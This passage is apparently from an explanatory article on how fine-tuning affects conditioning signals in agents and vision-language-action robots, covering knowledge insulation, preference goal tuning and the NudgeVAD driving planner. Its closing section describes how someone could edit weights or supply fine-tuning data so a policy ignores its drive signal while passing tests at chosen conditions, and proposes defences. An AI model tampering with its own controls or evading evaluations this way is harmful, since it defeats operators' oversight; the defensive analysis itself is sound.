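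Their remedy, knowledge insulation, lets the action module read the vision-language model's features but treats those features as constants when computing its gradients. The vision-language model learns about movement from a separate task, predicting actions written as discrete tokens, and continues to train on ordinary image and text data.

On a task where a robot had to put the named household items in a drawer, letting the gradients through to the vision-language model harmed the robot's ability to follow instructions. Freezing the model completely was worse, and performance was 0%, because its features had never been trained for robotics. When clearing a table, however, the robot also followed instructions well without the gradients being blocked, as long as training included the image and text data.

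π0.5 had an insulated pretraining stage, according to Zhang and Bisk, which might help explain why its attention still followed moved objects. But π0-FAST lost that ability without having a separate action module at all, so π0.5's more varied training data may matter more.

Insulation protects knowledge already in the pretrained part, but it doesn't force the action module to use that knowledge. Driess and colleagues report that their model still sometimes ignores instructions, probably because of correlations in the data. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found a related weakness in VLA-Adapter, whose designers tried to minimize changes to the vision-language model. VLA-Adapter still succeeded much less often when testers reworded familiar instructions. The "$b$ only" row in the forager's table shows the same limit.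 The hunger weight is frozen, but training shifts the bias enough to outweigh it.

Freezing the whole policy gives a stronger guarantee. Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Goal Tuning*, adapted Minecraft agents by training only the list of numbers that encodes the goal, $g$. They let the agent attempt a task around a hundred times, paired good attempts $\tau^+$ with bad ones $\tau^-$, and minimized

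$$L(g) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(\tau^+\mid g)}{\pi(\tau^+\mid g_{\text{ref}})} - \log\frac{\pi(\tau^-\mid g)}{\pi(\tau^-\mid g_{\text{ref}})}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi(\tau\mid g)$ is the probability of the actions in an attempt, $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the goal before tuning and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. This makes the good attempts likelier relative to the bad ones.

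Across 17 tasks, average performance rose by 72.0% for one agent and 81.6% for another. In unfamiliar environments, the method beat full fine-tuning by 13.4%. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) reports a similar advantage for robots controlled by a vision-language-action model (VLA). Using 10 attempts to learn which instructions to give an unchanged VLA worked at least as well as using 50 to fine-tune it.

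Because the policy's weights never change, its response to every other goal stays the same. But tuning can only select behaviour the policy can already produce. A drive also has to keep its meaning, so a designer can't replace hunger with whatever number works best. The designer could leave the drive inputs alone and add a separate tuned input for the new site, but the combination would need its own sweep, since a strong site input could drown out hunger as the bias did.

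A third option is to freeze a working policy and add a new signal beside it. *NudgeVAD* (Yang, Chen and Chen, 2026) adds a written instruction to a driving planner that already received a command to go left, right or straight. The instruction modulates the planner's features through FiLM, and a small network turns the result into a correction to the planned path. The FiLM scales start at 1, and the shifts and the correction start at 0, so the combined system initially drives exactly like the original.

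Yang and colleagues measured the average distance between the planned and actual paths over six seconds. When the command was reliable, adding the instruction to a fully trained planner reduced this distance by just 0.003 metres. When they replaced the command with a random one during both training and testing, the error was 3.166 metres without the instruction and 2.806 with it. A planner trained for as long without any instruction had an error of 3.118 metres.

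Freezing protected the planner, but the instruction became useful only when nothing else supplied the same information. FiLM helped in that case: a version with an equally large correction network but no FiLM had a larger error, 2.961 metres. For a forager that gains a new thirst input, the fine-tuning data would similarly need trips on which the old inputs don't reveal its thirst. Yang and colleagues note that a smaller error doesn't always mean better compliance with the instruction.

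### When someone wants the signal ignored

So far, the people doing the fine-tuning were not trying to remove the signal. Someone who wants to remove it and can edit any weight needs no training data. With concatenation, they can pick a value $m^*$, replace the bias $b$ with $b + W_m m^*$ and set $W_m$ to zero. The forager then always acts as if its drives were at $m^*$. With a hypernetwork, they can store $W(m^*)$ as ordinary weights, and with value heads, they can replace the drive levels in the weighted sum with constants. Even the rigid design that multiplies its whole score by the motive stops depending on the actual drives if someone feeds it a constant.

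Such an edit changes nothing when the drives are at $m^*$, so a performance test under those conditions would miss it, but a sweep across drive values would find it. Freezing, insulation and SAM can't prevent this kind of edit, because the person making it controls the training process and can leave them out.

Someone who can only submit fine-tuning data can't alter frozen weights or fixed multipliers, but they can supply examples that show the same action at every drive level. None of these experiments tested such a deliberate attack. The closest evidence is the accidental harm from dropping instructions at random.

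Protection against a determined editor has to come from outside the policy's architecture. The operator can restrict access to the weights and check a cryptographic signature before the agent runs, which would reveal any change since the last approved version. The operator can also repeat the sweep after every approved update, using situations that the data supplier couldn't predict. Someone who knew the test situations could train the forager to respond to its drives only in those situations.
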